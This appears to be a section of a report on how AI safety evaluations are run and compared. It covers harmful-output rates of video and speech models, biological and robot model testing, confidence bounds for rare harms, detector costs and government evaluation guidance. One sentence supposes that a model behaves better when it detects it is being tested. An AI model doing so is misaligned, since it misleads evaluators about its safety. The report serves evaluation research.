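The denominator can change a result even within one study. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Seedance 2.0 has an attack success rate of 34.02% across all requests, including 3,804 that produced no video, which the study counts as refusals. Experts judged 51.9% of the clips it did produce to be harmful. The lower figure describes the whole service with its filters, but the higher one would matter more to someone worried about the filters failing.

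LTX-2 and Seedance 2.0 handled all 11,024 requests, while MiniMax-H3 handled 9,324 and daVinci-MagiHuman 5,024. A ranking of all four generators would therefore partly reflect which kinds of input each could accept.

Comparisons over time are just as risky. Potter and colleagues found the highest average rate of harmful video in Pika, at 40%. LTX-2 reached 92% a year later, but it was tested with different requests and people graded its clips. With automated graders, its score would have been 55%. Chance variation between runs also makes all these figures less certain.

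Researchers could solve part of the problem by publishing how many requests each model refused, how many it misunderstood and how many it answered harmfully, along with the overlap between these groups. Readers could then calculate plain and conditional rates. They would still need common test items and a common grader to compare models across studies.

It would also help for independent researchers to repeat these experiments, because some of the original researchers work at companies whose models did well, though that is not evidence of bias. Several Omni-SafetyBench researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Omni was the highest-scoring open model on that benchmark. Two VMDT researchers work at Amazon, whose Nova Reel produced the least harmful video.

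### Real-world harm and unreleased models

None of the four studies measured whether anyone could cause harm with a model's output. To judge that, a tester would also need to know whether a criminal could follow the advice, whether viewers would believe a clip, and whether the same material was already easy to find. Like the main image tests, the headline rates don't account for severity. In *RedVox*, endorsing a stereotype and explaining how to commit a crime each count as one unsafe answer.

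The results could also understate what a determined attacker would achieve. Pan and colleagues used no adversarial jailbreaks, and *RedVox* deliberately used requests an ordinary person might make. Each *RedVox* test consisted of one request and one answer, so it could not show how a model behaves when a user persists.

Realistic speech test data is hard to collect. Although the *RedVox* volunteers were researchers, 61.5% were uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves reading harmful content. Only half agreed to release theirs, which cut the public dataset from 6,118 items to 3,414. The *RedVox* team would have preferred a hosted platform where developers could submit models for testing while the recordings stayed private, but it had no sustained funding for one. Such a platform would also keep the test items out of training data.

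All the models in these experiments were already available to users or outside researchers. An unreleased model may understand more, refuse less or run behind different filters, so an older model's score cannot replace a new test. Developers could run these benchmarks before release, but outside evaluators would need early access through an interface that accepts every kind of input. For video models, they would also have to pay to generate thousands of clips.

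## Laboratory and simulator tests of biological and robot models

Most models of DNA or proteins take in a biological sequence and return a score, a structure or another sequence. They do not converse, so evaluators cannot test them by sending harmful requests and counting the refusals. Finding out whether a designed sequence works may require a laboratory experiment. Robot models produce movements, whose safety depends on the objects and people around the robot. Laboratory experiments and robot trials are slow and expensive, and some would be dangerous, so evaluators mostly test both kinds of model on computers.

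### Why biological models need different tests

Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, as they report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. It can continue a sequence from its opening letters or calculate how likely a whole sequence is. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins. According to the company's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, which covers the open version, a user can supply part of a protein's sequence, structure or function and the model designs a protein to fit.

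Biological and robot models do not answer in words, so an attack success rate would mean little. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers developed most evaluation methods for language models, often to measure how much a chatbot helps a person. Testing a biological model requires a computational task, such as predicting how a change to a protein affects its function, rather than the list of questions that can test a chatbot.

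Even when an AI-generated design does well on a computer, somebody has to make and test it to learn whether it is useful or dangerous, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Biological models redesigned proteins in ways that the software could miss, which looked alarming. However, the proteins were not active enough in the laboratory, and the suppliers' software could be patched.

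Testing a dangerous design in a laboratory could cause an accident. Pannu and colleagues report that the US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which measure a similar ability on something harmless. OpenAI's test on the human protein SHP2 uses the same approach. A proxy has to be close enough to the dangerous task for the results to apply to it and harmless enough to run safely, but these two aims often conflict.

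### Substitutes for a laboratory test

Evaluators can check a model's predictions against measurements that were not in its training data. For proteins, the measurements often come from experiments in which researchers make many slightly altered versions of a protein and record how well each one works. The model scores each version by the likelihood it assigns to the sequence. Evaluators then calculate a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the versions in the same order as the experiment and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

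The Evo 2 team used this method to check a safety measure. They had excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Brixi and colleagues found that the trained model had high (poor) perplexity on these genomes. Its scores also did not correlate with measurements of proteins from viruses that infect people, although it did well on bacterial and human proteins. For the protein comparison, the team repurposed ProteinGym, a benchmark that other researchers had built to measure general performance.

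These results are good evidence that the omission weakened the model as released. They do not fully support the claim in Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* that the scientists "ensured" the model would give no productive answers about these pathogens. The developers ran both checks themselves, and the checks tested only prediction, not whether the model could help design something harmful. The journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), appeared in *Nature* about a year after the team made the weights public.

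Zakaria (2026) notes in *Global Risk Index* that people could also use the models that advance biomedical research to cause harm. A high score on a general benchmark therefore shows that a model is capable, but not whether it can do anything dangerous. A low average can also hide a strong result on a single dangerous task.

Designs are harder to score than predictions because there is no measured answer to compare them with. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, published in 2025, found that tests of generated genomes mostly measured how statistically similar the genomes were to real ones. Many of these tests could reward a model for reproducing sequences close to its training data. At the time, nobody had built any of Evo 2's generated genomes and tested them in living cells.

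That evidence is now old. *From prompts to genomes*, from October 2026, reports that genome language models have since produced viable and substantially new designs. It also notes that the less a design resembles anything in nature, the less evaluators can infer about it from known sequences. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes a harmless example, a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% similar to that of its closest known relative. Software that judged designs by their resemblance to known proteins could provide little information about this one.

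Expert review is another substitute. Before releasing the open version of ESM3, EvolutionaryScale consulted experts who concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Their conclusion depends partly on how highly they valued the benefits, so it does not measure what the model can do.

*Virologist Opinions* asked virologists what evidence would show that an AI model could design a new pathogen. Most wanted laboratory data, and none suggested that computer results alone would be enough. Most were also unfamiliar with red teaming and other ways of evaluating AI. A reviewer would ideally understand AI, biosecurity and national security, but Hanke and colleagues say that very few people have this combination of knowledge.

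Evaluators can also compare a new model with tools that are already available. If an existing open model can do everything the new one can, releasing the new one may add little danger. This comparison is easy to make, but it is only useful if the existing tools are an acceptable baseline. A series of models could also each add a little ability, so that every release looks harmless compared with the last one even though the total change is large.

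All these methods can miss what happens when people combine tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) pays particular attention to agents that use biological tools. An agent could operate a biological tool for a user who lacks the specialist skill it normally requires. Testing the tool alone, or the agent without the tool, would not measure this effect.

### How many biological models have safety tests

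Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has counted published safety measures. Its *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in early 2026, used language models to screen about 34,000 papers and identified 1,196 models released since September 2024. These include leading general-purpose language models as well as specialised biological ones.

Only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, such as an analysis of threats or a consultation with biosecurity experts, and 2.3% had a reported evaluation, meaning a test of whether the model could perform a risky task. Leading language models made up 68% of this second group. The rest were about nine specialised biological models, fewer than 1% of all the specialised models.

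Safeguards were almost as rare. Epoch AI found them in 95% of the leading language models but only 1.4% of the others, or about 17 models. Of these, 65% used safety techniques after the main training and 35% left hazardous data out of training. Leaving data out is not a lasting safeguard once the weights are public, because other people can train the model further. Epoch AI's earlier *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* reported safeguards in fewer than 3% of models, though the most capable ones tended to have more.

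The true figures could be somewhat higher, because some tests go unpublished and Epoch AI had little information about drug companies' in-house models. Its staff checked every reported safeguard by hand, which removed false reports but could not recover safeguards the software missed. But the survey did not examine whether any safeguard works, so the 1.4% figure may overstate the protection.

About one in five models in the survey adapts an earlier model. Developers built 58 of these on ESM-2, a family of protein models. Evaluators could therefore learn something about many models by testing a few widely used base models well. They would still have to test an adapted model separately if its developer had added sensitive data.

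### The case against testing every model

One can reasonably argue that the missing tests matter little, because many biological models do narrow and harmless work, such as predicting whether two proteins will interact. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the available research, much of which it described as speculative, did not show an immediate risk from either biological tools or language models. Its conclusion about language models is out of date, because OpenAI now treats Astra as able to help novices create known threats. Its conclusion about biological tools has more support. *From capability uplift to capability governance*, published in August 2026, repeats a finding by the US National Academies that AI helps most with ideas and designs, while laboratory validation remains a major bottleneck.

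Testing would also fall on people with little money for it. Universities produce the vast majority of the published models in Epoch AI's survey. Hanke and colleagues note that evaluations take substantial resources and some would need laboratory work. They warn that slow, mandatory reviews could delay useful research or push it to places with weaker oversight. Smaller laboratories may struggle even with much lighter duties. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) doubt that some could maintain even a simple system for registering users.

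However, the evidence that most models are safe is weaker for the most capable ones. Hanke and colleagues state that most models pose no substantial risk, citing the Global Risk Index, a study by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises the index's results for 57 leading tools. The index rated 13 of them red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up, leaving only 29 (51%) in neither group. These results do not contradict the general claim, because leading tools are probably riskier than ordinary ones, but that claim is a poor reason to leave the leading tools untested.

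### Testing only above a stated level of risk

Several proposals would reserve close scrutiny for a minority of models. Carter and Butchello divide biological tools into four levels of risk. The lowest includes models that predict interactions between proteins, and the highest includes models trained on data from dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools in the top two levels than in the bottom two. A tool moves up if it uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike those in nature or works across many kinds of organism.

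Carter and Butchello use the levels mainly to decide who should have access, but the levels could also be used to decide which models need tests. They place a broad foundation model at the second-lowest level if nobody has validated it experimentally. That may be a fair estimate of present danger when deciding access, but the rule would have to change before it was used for testing. It would otherwise be circular, because a model could be excused from tests on the ground that nobody had tested it.

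Hanke and colleagues propose a review before training begins if the developer can reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous ability, or if the training data includes sensitive pathogen data. The first condition suits biological models better than chatbots, because developers often build a biological model for one known purpose. It works less well for a broad model such as Evo 2, whose abilities are harder to foresee. The second condition requires less judgment, since a developer knows what is in the training data.

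The review could also commit the developer to later tests. For example, a developer might agree in advance to restrict access if an evaluation finds a certain ability. Pannu and colleagues likewise want developers to set thresholds before testing, and to begin with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. The two proposals are not fully independent, because Pannu, Hanke and two others worked on both.

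Computing power alone would be a poor trigger. Where developers reported enough for an estimate, the biological models in Epoch AI's survey used between 10^17 and 10^24 operations in training. The largest therefore used about a hundredth of the 10^26-operation threshold in California's SB 53. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Epoch AI also thinks the amount and quality of data limit these models more than computing does.

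Selective testing has weaknesses too. Under Hanke and colleagues' plan, academic researchers would have to flag their own models, even if a review might cost money or put future funding at risk. Reviewers may also disagree about what a developer could "reasonably" expect. The proposal includes a second independent reviewer and an anonymised register of past decisions, which would at least show how often reviewers disagree. RAND plans a calculator for developers to assess their own models, but says it will not serve as a safety certificate.

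Selective testing is still the better approach. Fully testing more than a thousand models would occupy scarce laboratories and experts with tools that can do little harm, while current practice leaves even most red-rated tools without a known test. A short check of purpose and training data would cost a university little. The few models that need more expensive tests could then get them, and the developer would not have to do all the work. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that CAISI test the most advanced biological design tools, including non-commercial ones.

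For now, any such scheme in the United States would be largely voluntary. A July 2026 federal policy covers plans to create certain dangerous agents first designed on a computer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing models, unless an entity of concern is involved.

### Robot safety in simulators

Many robot models are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes how RT-2, an influential early example, represented robot actions as tokens, the same kind of units a language model uses for text. Unlike most biological models, these models take instructions in words, so evaluators can test them with harmful requests. Evaluators must also test harmless requests, because a robot can injure someone while carrying out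 an ordinary task.

Evaluators therefore distinguish between physical and semantic safety. Physical safety includes avoiding collisions with people and objects. Semantic safety depends on what an action means in its setting. For instance, handing a knife to a small child is unsafe even if the robot moves smoothly and accurately. Some benchmarks, such as *HazardArena* (2026), focus on semantic safety.

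*ForesightSafety-VLA*, a benchmark from June 2026, covers both with 66 base scenarios in 13 categories, grouped into three families: physical interaction, the instruction and what the robot sees. Evaluators can vary the scene layout, the wording of the command or the camera view in a controlled way. If a robot becomes unsafe when only the wording changes, they know where to look for the cause. The benchmark also examines safety during the task, which matters because a robot can hit something on the way and still reach its goal. Each category averages only about five base scenarios, so a good score in one category covers a small range of situations.

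*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) generates its scenarios from a formal description of each task, with explicit safety limits and random variation in the surroundings. The scenarios range from static clutter to moving obstacles. The researchers tested eight vision-language-action models for physical safety and two other models for semantic reasoning, so the results cannot show whether a robot model that avoids collisions also recognises a dangerous instruction. A developer would need both results for the same model before releasing it.

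### Between the simulator and the real robot

A simulator can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times without hurting anyone. It uses a physics engine, software that approximates physical laws, to calculate what happens. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robotic Video World Models* that these approximations make the calculations feasible but reduce realism, especially for soft objects such as cloth. The resulting difference between simulated and real behaviour is called the sim-to-real gap. For example, a robot arm that handles a simulated bag safely might crush or drop a real one.

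Tests on physical robots avoid this problem, but they need equipment and staff, and rare accidents take many trials to detect. If a robot completes 100 independent trials without an accident, the tester can be 95% confident only that its accident rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an accident, or 250 hours at five minutes each, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested.

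More simulated trials reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but they cannot correct an error in the simulator. If simulated floors are slightly less slippery than real ones, running a million trials will repeat that error a million times. Testers can estimate the effect of such errors by running a sample of scenes both in the simulator and in the real world and comparing the accident rates.

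World models offer another way to test robots. A world model is an AI model that learns to predict how a scene will change, so engineers do not have to program the physics by hand. In one common type, the prediction has the form:

next state ~ p(next state | current state, action)

The robot model chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the robot model responds to that prediction. This repeats until the task ends. Video world models predict the result by generating the frames the robot's camera would see. They can show soft objects more realistically than a conventional simulator and cost much less to use than physical robots.

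A survey by Mei and colleagues found that video models still produce scenes that break the laws of physics, with objects that appear, vanish or change shape, and that they have particular trouble following instructions in long videos. These problems are reasons to doubt the researchers' optimism that video models can replace much physical testing without making the results less reliable. Such errors could be serious in a safety test. If a glass disappears just before the robot's arm would have hit it, the test records a safe movement. The opposite error, an accident that would not have happened, wastes time but is easier to catch by repeating the scene on a real robot.

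World models can also be unsafe themselves. Mei and colleagues list harmful content and inadequate safeguards among the unsolved problems of video generation. A developer releasing a video world model would therefore need to test both the accuracy of its predictions and the content users could make with it.

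## How far evaluation scores can be repeated and compared

Two testers can run the same benchmark on the same model and get different scores, even if the model works only with text. They may use different software, prompts or interfaces, or allow a different number of tries, and scores also vary by chance between runs. This makes it hard to tell before a release whether a new model is safer than the last one, or whether an outside evaluator's figure contradicts the developer's.

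### One model, several scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize, which organises the test, verified that result. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Both scores are correct. The standard score is better for comparing Astra with other models on the same setup, and the adapted score is better evidence of what Astra can do with software that suits it. If this had been a test for a dangerous ability, a tester with only the standard setup would have underestimated Astra by nearly 30 points. But an adapted setup can do some of the model's work for it, so readers need to know what the adaptation involved.

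The interface matters too. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the ChatGPT website and the API, the interface that programmers use. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. On each interface, they asked every question three times with web search and three times without, collecting 4,812 answers within a week.

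| Test and search setting | Accuracy, website | Accuracy, API | Questions with inconsistent answers, website | Questions with inconsistent answers, API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ, search off | 79.1% | 81.9% | 14.7% | 13.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 75.9% | 77.8% | 21.2% | 19.2% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 85.9% | 88.5% | 12.3% | 6.4% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 84.4% | 80.6% | 8.4% | 12.8% |

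The API was more accurate than the website in three of the four comparisons. The exception was SafetyBench with search on, because turning search on lowered the API's score by about eight points and the website's by only 1.5. The differences on BBQ were small enough to be due to chance.

Individual answers changed a good deal, which the averages don't show. With search on, the website gave inconsistent answers to about one BBQ question in five. Some of the variation came from the interface itself. Answers from the two interfaces disagreed 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as repeated answers from whichever interface was less consistent.

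The website adds its own standing instructions and moderation, which the researchers deliberately left in place, so their audit shows that the interface matters but not which part of it is responsible. The audit also covers only one model in one week. Still, it calls for caution when an evaluator tests a model through the API but most of the public will use it through an app.

The audit provides much less evidence on refusals. The model refused only six times, on four questions, and usually answered the same question on another run. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. Their concern is reasonable, but six refusals of multiple-choice questions can't show how often repeating a seriously harmful request would get an answer.

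The rule for counting repeated tries can change a score as much as the setup does. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the same five averaged 86%.

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent. In k tries:

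P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success every time) = p^k

The first formula suits dangerous abilities if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise a success. A model that completes a task in 10% of tries has about an 88% chance of completing it at least once in 20 tries. The second formula suits safeguards, which have to work every time. A filter that stops 97% of attempts has only a 74% chance of stopping ten in a row. A single-try average would understate the risk in both cases.

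### What the margin of error covers

A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. This example comes from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide by the AI safety institute within Canada's industry ministry (ISED). The interval estimates how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better.

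Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, though. If both models answered the same 100 questions, a tester can compare their answers question by question. This removes the effect of some questions being harder than others, and can reveal a smaller difference between the models.

NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces the publication AI 800-3, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the latter includes uncertainty about which questions happened to be in the test. Running each question more times reduces the uncertainty in both, but it can't make up for having few questions.

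NIST's statisticians recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. When they applied it to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to one question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one using small tables and the other testing whether arguments were logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more from question to question. This difference matters for safety tests because a developer can more easily find and fix failures that always occur on the same few requests than occasional failures that could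 occur on any request.

### No harmful output in 300 trials

Some harms are so rare that a test may not find any, and testers can easily read too much into a result of zero. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent requests and sees no harmful output. If the true rate of harm is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes the probability 5%. For n trials:

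(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials the bound is 0.99%, so the tester can't rule out harmful answers to about one request in 100. With 3,000 trials it is 0.1%, the same as for the robot trials described earlier. That would still allow about 1,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests.

A small test will usually miss a harm that occurs once in a thousand requests. With 300 trials, the chance of missing it is 74%. If the tester sees one harmful output in 300, the upper bound on the harm's rate rises to about 1.6%.

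These figures depend on the trials being independent, which they often aren't. A tester might reach 300 trials by asking 30 questions ten times each. If the outcome depends entirely on the question, the repeats add no information, so the test has only 30 independent trials and the upper bound is about 10%.

Usually the repeats add something, and a common approximation gives the number of independent trials they are worth:

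effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tries per question, and ρ is the correlation between tries at the same question. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the bound is about 5%. The formula is only a rough guide when the test has found no harm, because the tester then has no data to estimate ρ from. The tester would have to use an estimate from an earlier model or a similar test.

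The 24 versions of each request in *Omni-SafetyBench* give much less independent evidence about rare harms than 24 separate requests would, because they all restate the same request. Trials can also share a fault. If a harness cuts off long answers, it may cut off the harmful part every time. If a model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested, another 3,000 trials in the same setting will overstate its safety in the same way.

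In *Multi2AV-Safety*, automated graders also missed at least 35% of the clips that experts judged harmful. If a grader with that miss rate flagged none of 300 clips, the upper bound on the share of harmful clips would be about 1.5% rather than 1%. This correction assumes that the grader is equally likely to miss every kind of harm. If it never detects harmful sound, for instance, testing more clips won't reveal that harm.

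The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Attackers pick requests they expect to work and change them after seeing each answer. A tester studying attackers therefore has to imitate this behaviour, and the simple formula then no longer applies.

### Choosing between two detectors

A filter or automated grader can miss something harmful or raise a false alarm about something harmless. The better of two detectors may depend on how common harm is. NIST has long used a detection cost function to compare speaker recognition systems, which identify people by their voices:

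Cost = C_miss × P_miss × P_target + C_fa × P_fa × (1 − P_target)

C_miss and C_fa are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. P_miss is the share of harmful items that the detector misses, and P_fa is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. P_target is the share of all items that are harmful.

Suppose the penalty is 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. System A misses 10% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. System B misses 2% and wrongly flags 10%.

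| Share of items that are harmful | Cost of system A | Cost of system B | Better system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.010 + 0.0099 = 0.0199 | 0.002 + 0.099 = 0.101 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.500 + 0.005 = 0.505 | 0.100 + 0.050 = 0.150 | B |

If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, B catches eight more of them than A but raises 891 more false alarms. If 5,000 are harmful, B catches 400 more and raises 450 more false alarms. The two systems' errors are equally bad overall when about 10% of requests are harmful.

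Safety benchmarks often consist largely of harmful requests, whereas most requests to an ordinary chatbot are harmless. A developer who chose a filter by its benchmark results could therefore pick one that works worse on its own service. A developer who tested on ordinary traffic could also pick the wrong filter if attackers then arrived in large numbers.

How much worse a miss is than a false alarm is a matter of judgment. Even if only 1% of requests are harmful, B becomes the better system once a miss is considered more than about 111 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would accept that ratio for help with a biological weapon but not for a rude joke. If evaluators publish both error rates, readers can apply their own judgment of how bad each error is and their own estimate of how common harmful requests are.

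### What governments have agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published their conclusions in February 2026 in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

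They agreed on eight points. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as finding a model's best performance or its ordinary performance
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
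- report uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures.

Two evaluators could follow all eight of these sensible principles and still get scores that nobody could compare. Members and industry did not settle the harder questions, such as whether every evaluation needs a risk model (an account of how the thing measured could lead to real harm). They also left open what to prioritise when money and time are short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. An outside evaluator and a developer could disagree about any of these before a release.

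The agreement also depends more on American guidance than one might expect from the number of members. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and says it reflects much of CAISI's existing work.

In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed more detailed guidance, *Best Practice*. It gives non-binding advice to outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Its main recommendations cover four parts of that work.

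**Elicitation.** Evaluators should tune prompts and settings on separate questions from those used for the final score. Otherwise they may find a prompt that happens to suit the scored questions and overestimate the model's ability. The suggested starting point is two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score.

Evaluators should score every model with the same criteria and graders, but they may vary the prompts if the aim is to find out what each model can do. They should check automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample.

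**Repetition.** Evaluators should run each question several times, report uncertainty and, where possible, calculate in advance how many questions they need.

Evaluators should keep full logs of the model and the grader, and record the model version, the settings, the exact code version and whether safeguards were on. They should also name the company that hosted the model, because hosts may compress the weights or limit the length of inputs. Even with random sampling turned off, a hosted model can give different answers to the same question.

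The advice on splitting questions prevents a common error, but it makes scores on small tests less precise. A benchmark of 100 questions would leave only 20 to 30 for the final score. If a model answered 21 of 25 correctly, the 95% interval would run from about 65% to 94%. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that large benchmarks don't need to set aside so much for tuning. Small, expensive sets of expert questions, such as the 156 in OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, have no questions to spare.

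The guidance leaves out much of what happens before a release. It does not cover red teaming or refusal tests, so it offers no agreed way to measure an attack success rate. It also excludes agents, tests of a model's tendency to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It does not address how to build new tests or interpret results.

The February statement does not mention models that handle images, sound, video, biological sequences or robot actions, and the July guidance is only for language models. Evaluators of these other models can still use the advice on logs, repetition and separate tuning questions. But neither document covers how many frames of a video to show a grader, or how to deal with misunderstood requests, which conditional safety metrics leave out of the calculation.

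Advice to give every model the same grader may be misleading, because it is sound only if the grader makes similar errors on each model. The automated graders in *Multi2AV-Safety* made different errors on different models, so the comparison was unfair even though every model was scored the same way.

### What the joint tests found

For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Network members led by Singapore also jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five subjects, among them privacy, violent crime and resistance to jailbreaks.

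The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of automated graders compared with human reviewers both varied with the language and the kind of harm, so part of an apparent difference between languages could come from the grader. Members concluded that testers needed translations suited to each culture, more thorough trials of the instructions for automated graders, and clearer guidelines for human graders.

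A later joint exercise covered agents, with one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cybersecurity. Members focused on problems with the test methods and did not try to rank the models. That was reasonable for a young field, but it means the exercise can't show whether ten government bodies would reach the same conclusion about a new model.

The next guidance will probably not fill the gap for images, sound or robots, because members plan to give particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Several members have meanwhile published their own answers to the open questions from February. France's evaluation institute, for example, advises testers with few resources to work out which decision a result could change, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper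 testing is worthwhile.

### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

The Network's guidance builds on a NIST document, AI 800-2, that is still a draft. NIST announced the first public version in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and deals with language models and agents built on them. NIST's list of AI news from February to late November 2026 includes no final version.

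CAISI, which wrote the draft, has since become NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by its staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists several unanswered questions, including how sensitive benchmark results are to the choice of prompt and how well tests before release predict risk afterwards.

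Encarnación and colleagues are concerned that evaluators who follow the draft using only the API, and who report mainly accuracy, will miss the inconsistent answers and refusals that the audit found. To test the public chat interface, the researchers had to automate browser sessions and space out their requests. Developers or governments could help by providing a stable way to test it.

NIST has published two other relevant drafts. The first, from August, mentions models that handle several kinds of data. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing tests to suit an organisation's own goals. The method can therefore be used for a speech or video model, but it does little to make results comparable, because two organisations could follow the same four stages and end up with entirely different tests.

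The second draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, the extent to which a model improves a person's ability to do something ("SI" is short for super intelligence). It appeared on 24 November, and comments are open until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies, which the Network's July guidance does not cover, are directly relevant to thresholds such as OpenAI's for biological threats.

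### Whether to set standards now

Common standards would make scores easier to compare, which would answer the Frontier Model Forum's complaint about outside evaluators' results. They would also save time by settling in advance many questions about settings, the number of tries and what to publish. Arguing with a developer about these can use up much of the few weeks available before a release.

One argument against standard tests is that they go out of date as models improve. Once nearly all models get high scores, the scores no longer distinguish between them. Developers may also train models on the test questions, either deliberately or accidentally because the questions are on the internet. A standard written today would also be designed for text, so evaluators of speech or video might transcribe their material to fit it, even though transcription loses information.

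These objections apply mainly to fixed sets of questions. Governments could begin by standardising procedure and reporting, and leave evaluators free to change the questions. A common report could include:

- the model version, host, interface and settings, and whether safeguards were on
- the number of different questions and the number of tries at each
- refusals, misunderstandings and harmful answers as separate counts
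- the grader's rates of misses and false alarms, checked against people
- confidence intervals and any financial tie between evaluator and developer.

This list isn't specific to text, so an evaluator of a video generator could fill it in now. In July 2026, NIST published draft templates for the documentation that accompanies AI systems, and CAISI has a template for evaluation reports. ISED expects such templates to spread but warns that overly rigid rules may encourage gaming or hold back better methods.

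Standard reports would not make every pair of scores comparable. Full documentation of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results explains why they differ, but it can't show how another company's model would score with an equally well-adapted setup. To compare models, evaluators still need some shared questions. For dangerous abilities, they should report scores from both a standard setup and the best setup they could find.

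Developers can also learn to do well on a known test procedure without seeing the questions. Both problems are easier to manage if outside bodies hold the shared questions and replace them regularly. ISED thinks that evaluators would have to withhold a large part of a test to reduce contamination substantially, since developers can use published questions to generate similar training data. NIST is setting up a programme, AITE, to run tests on hidden data. Outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes, however, so someone independent of both the developer and the test's designers would have to review them.

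When evaluators replace a set of questions, they could run the old and new sets on the same few models. Without that overlap, nobody could tell whether a lower score came from a safer model or an easier test.

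## What evaluators can find with different levels of access

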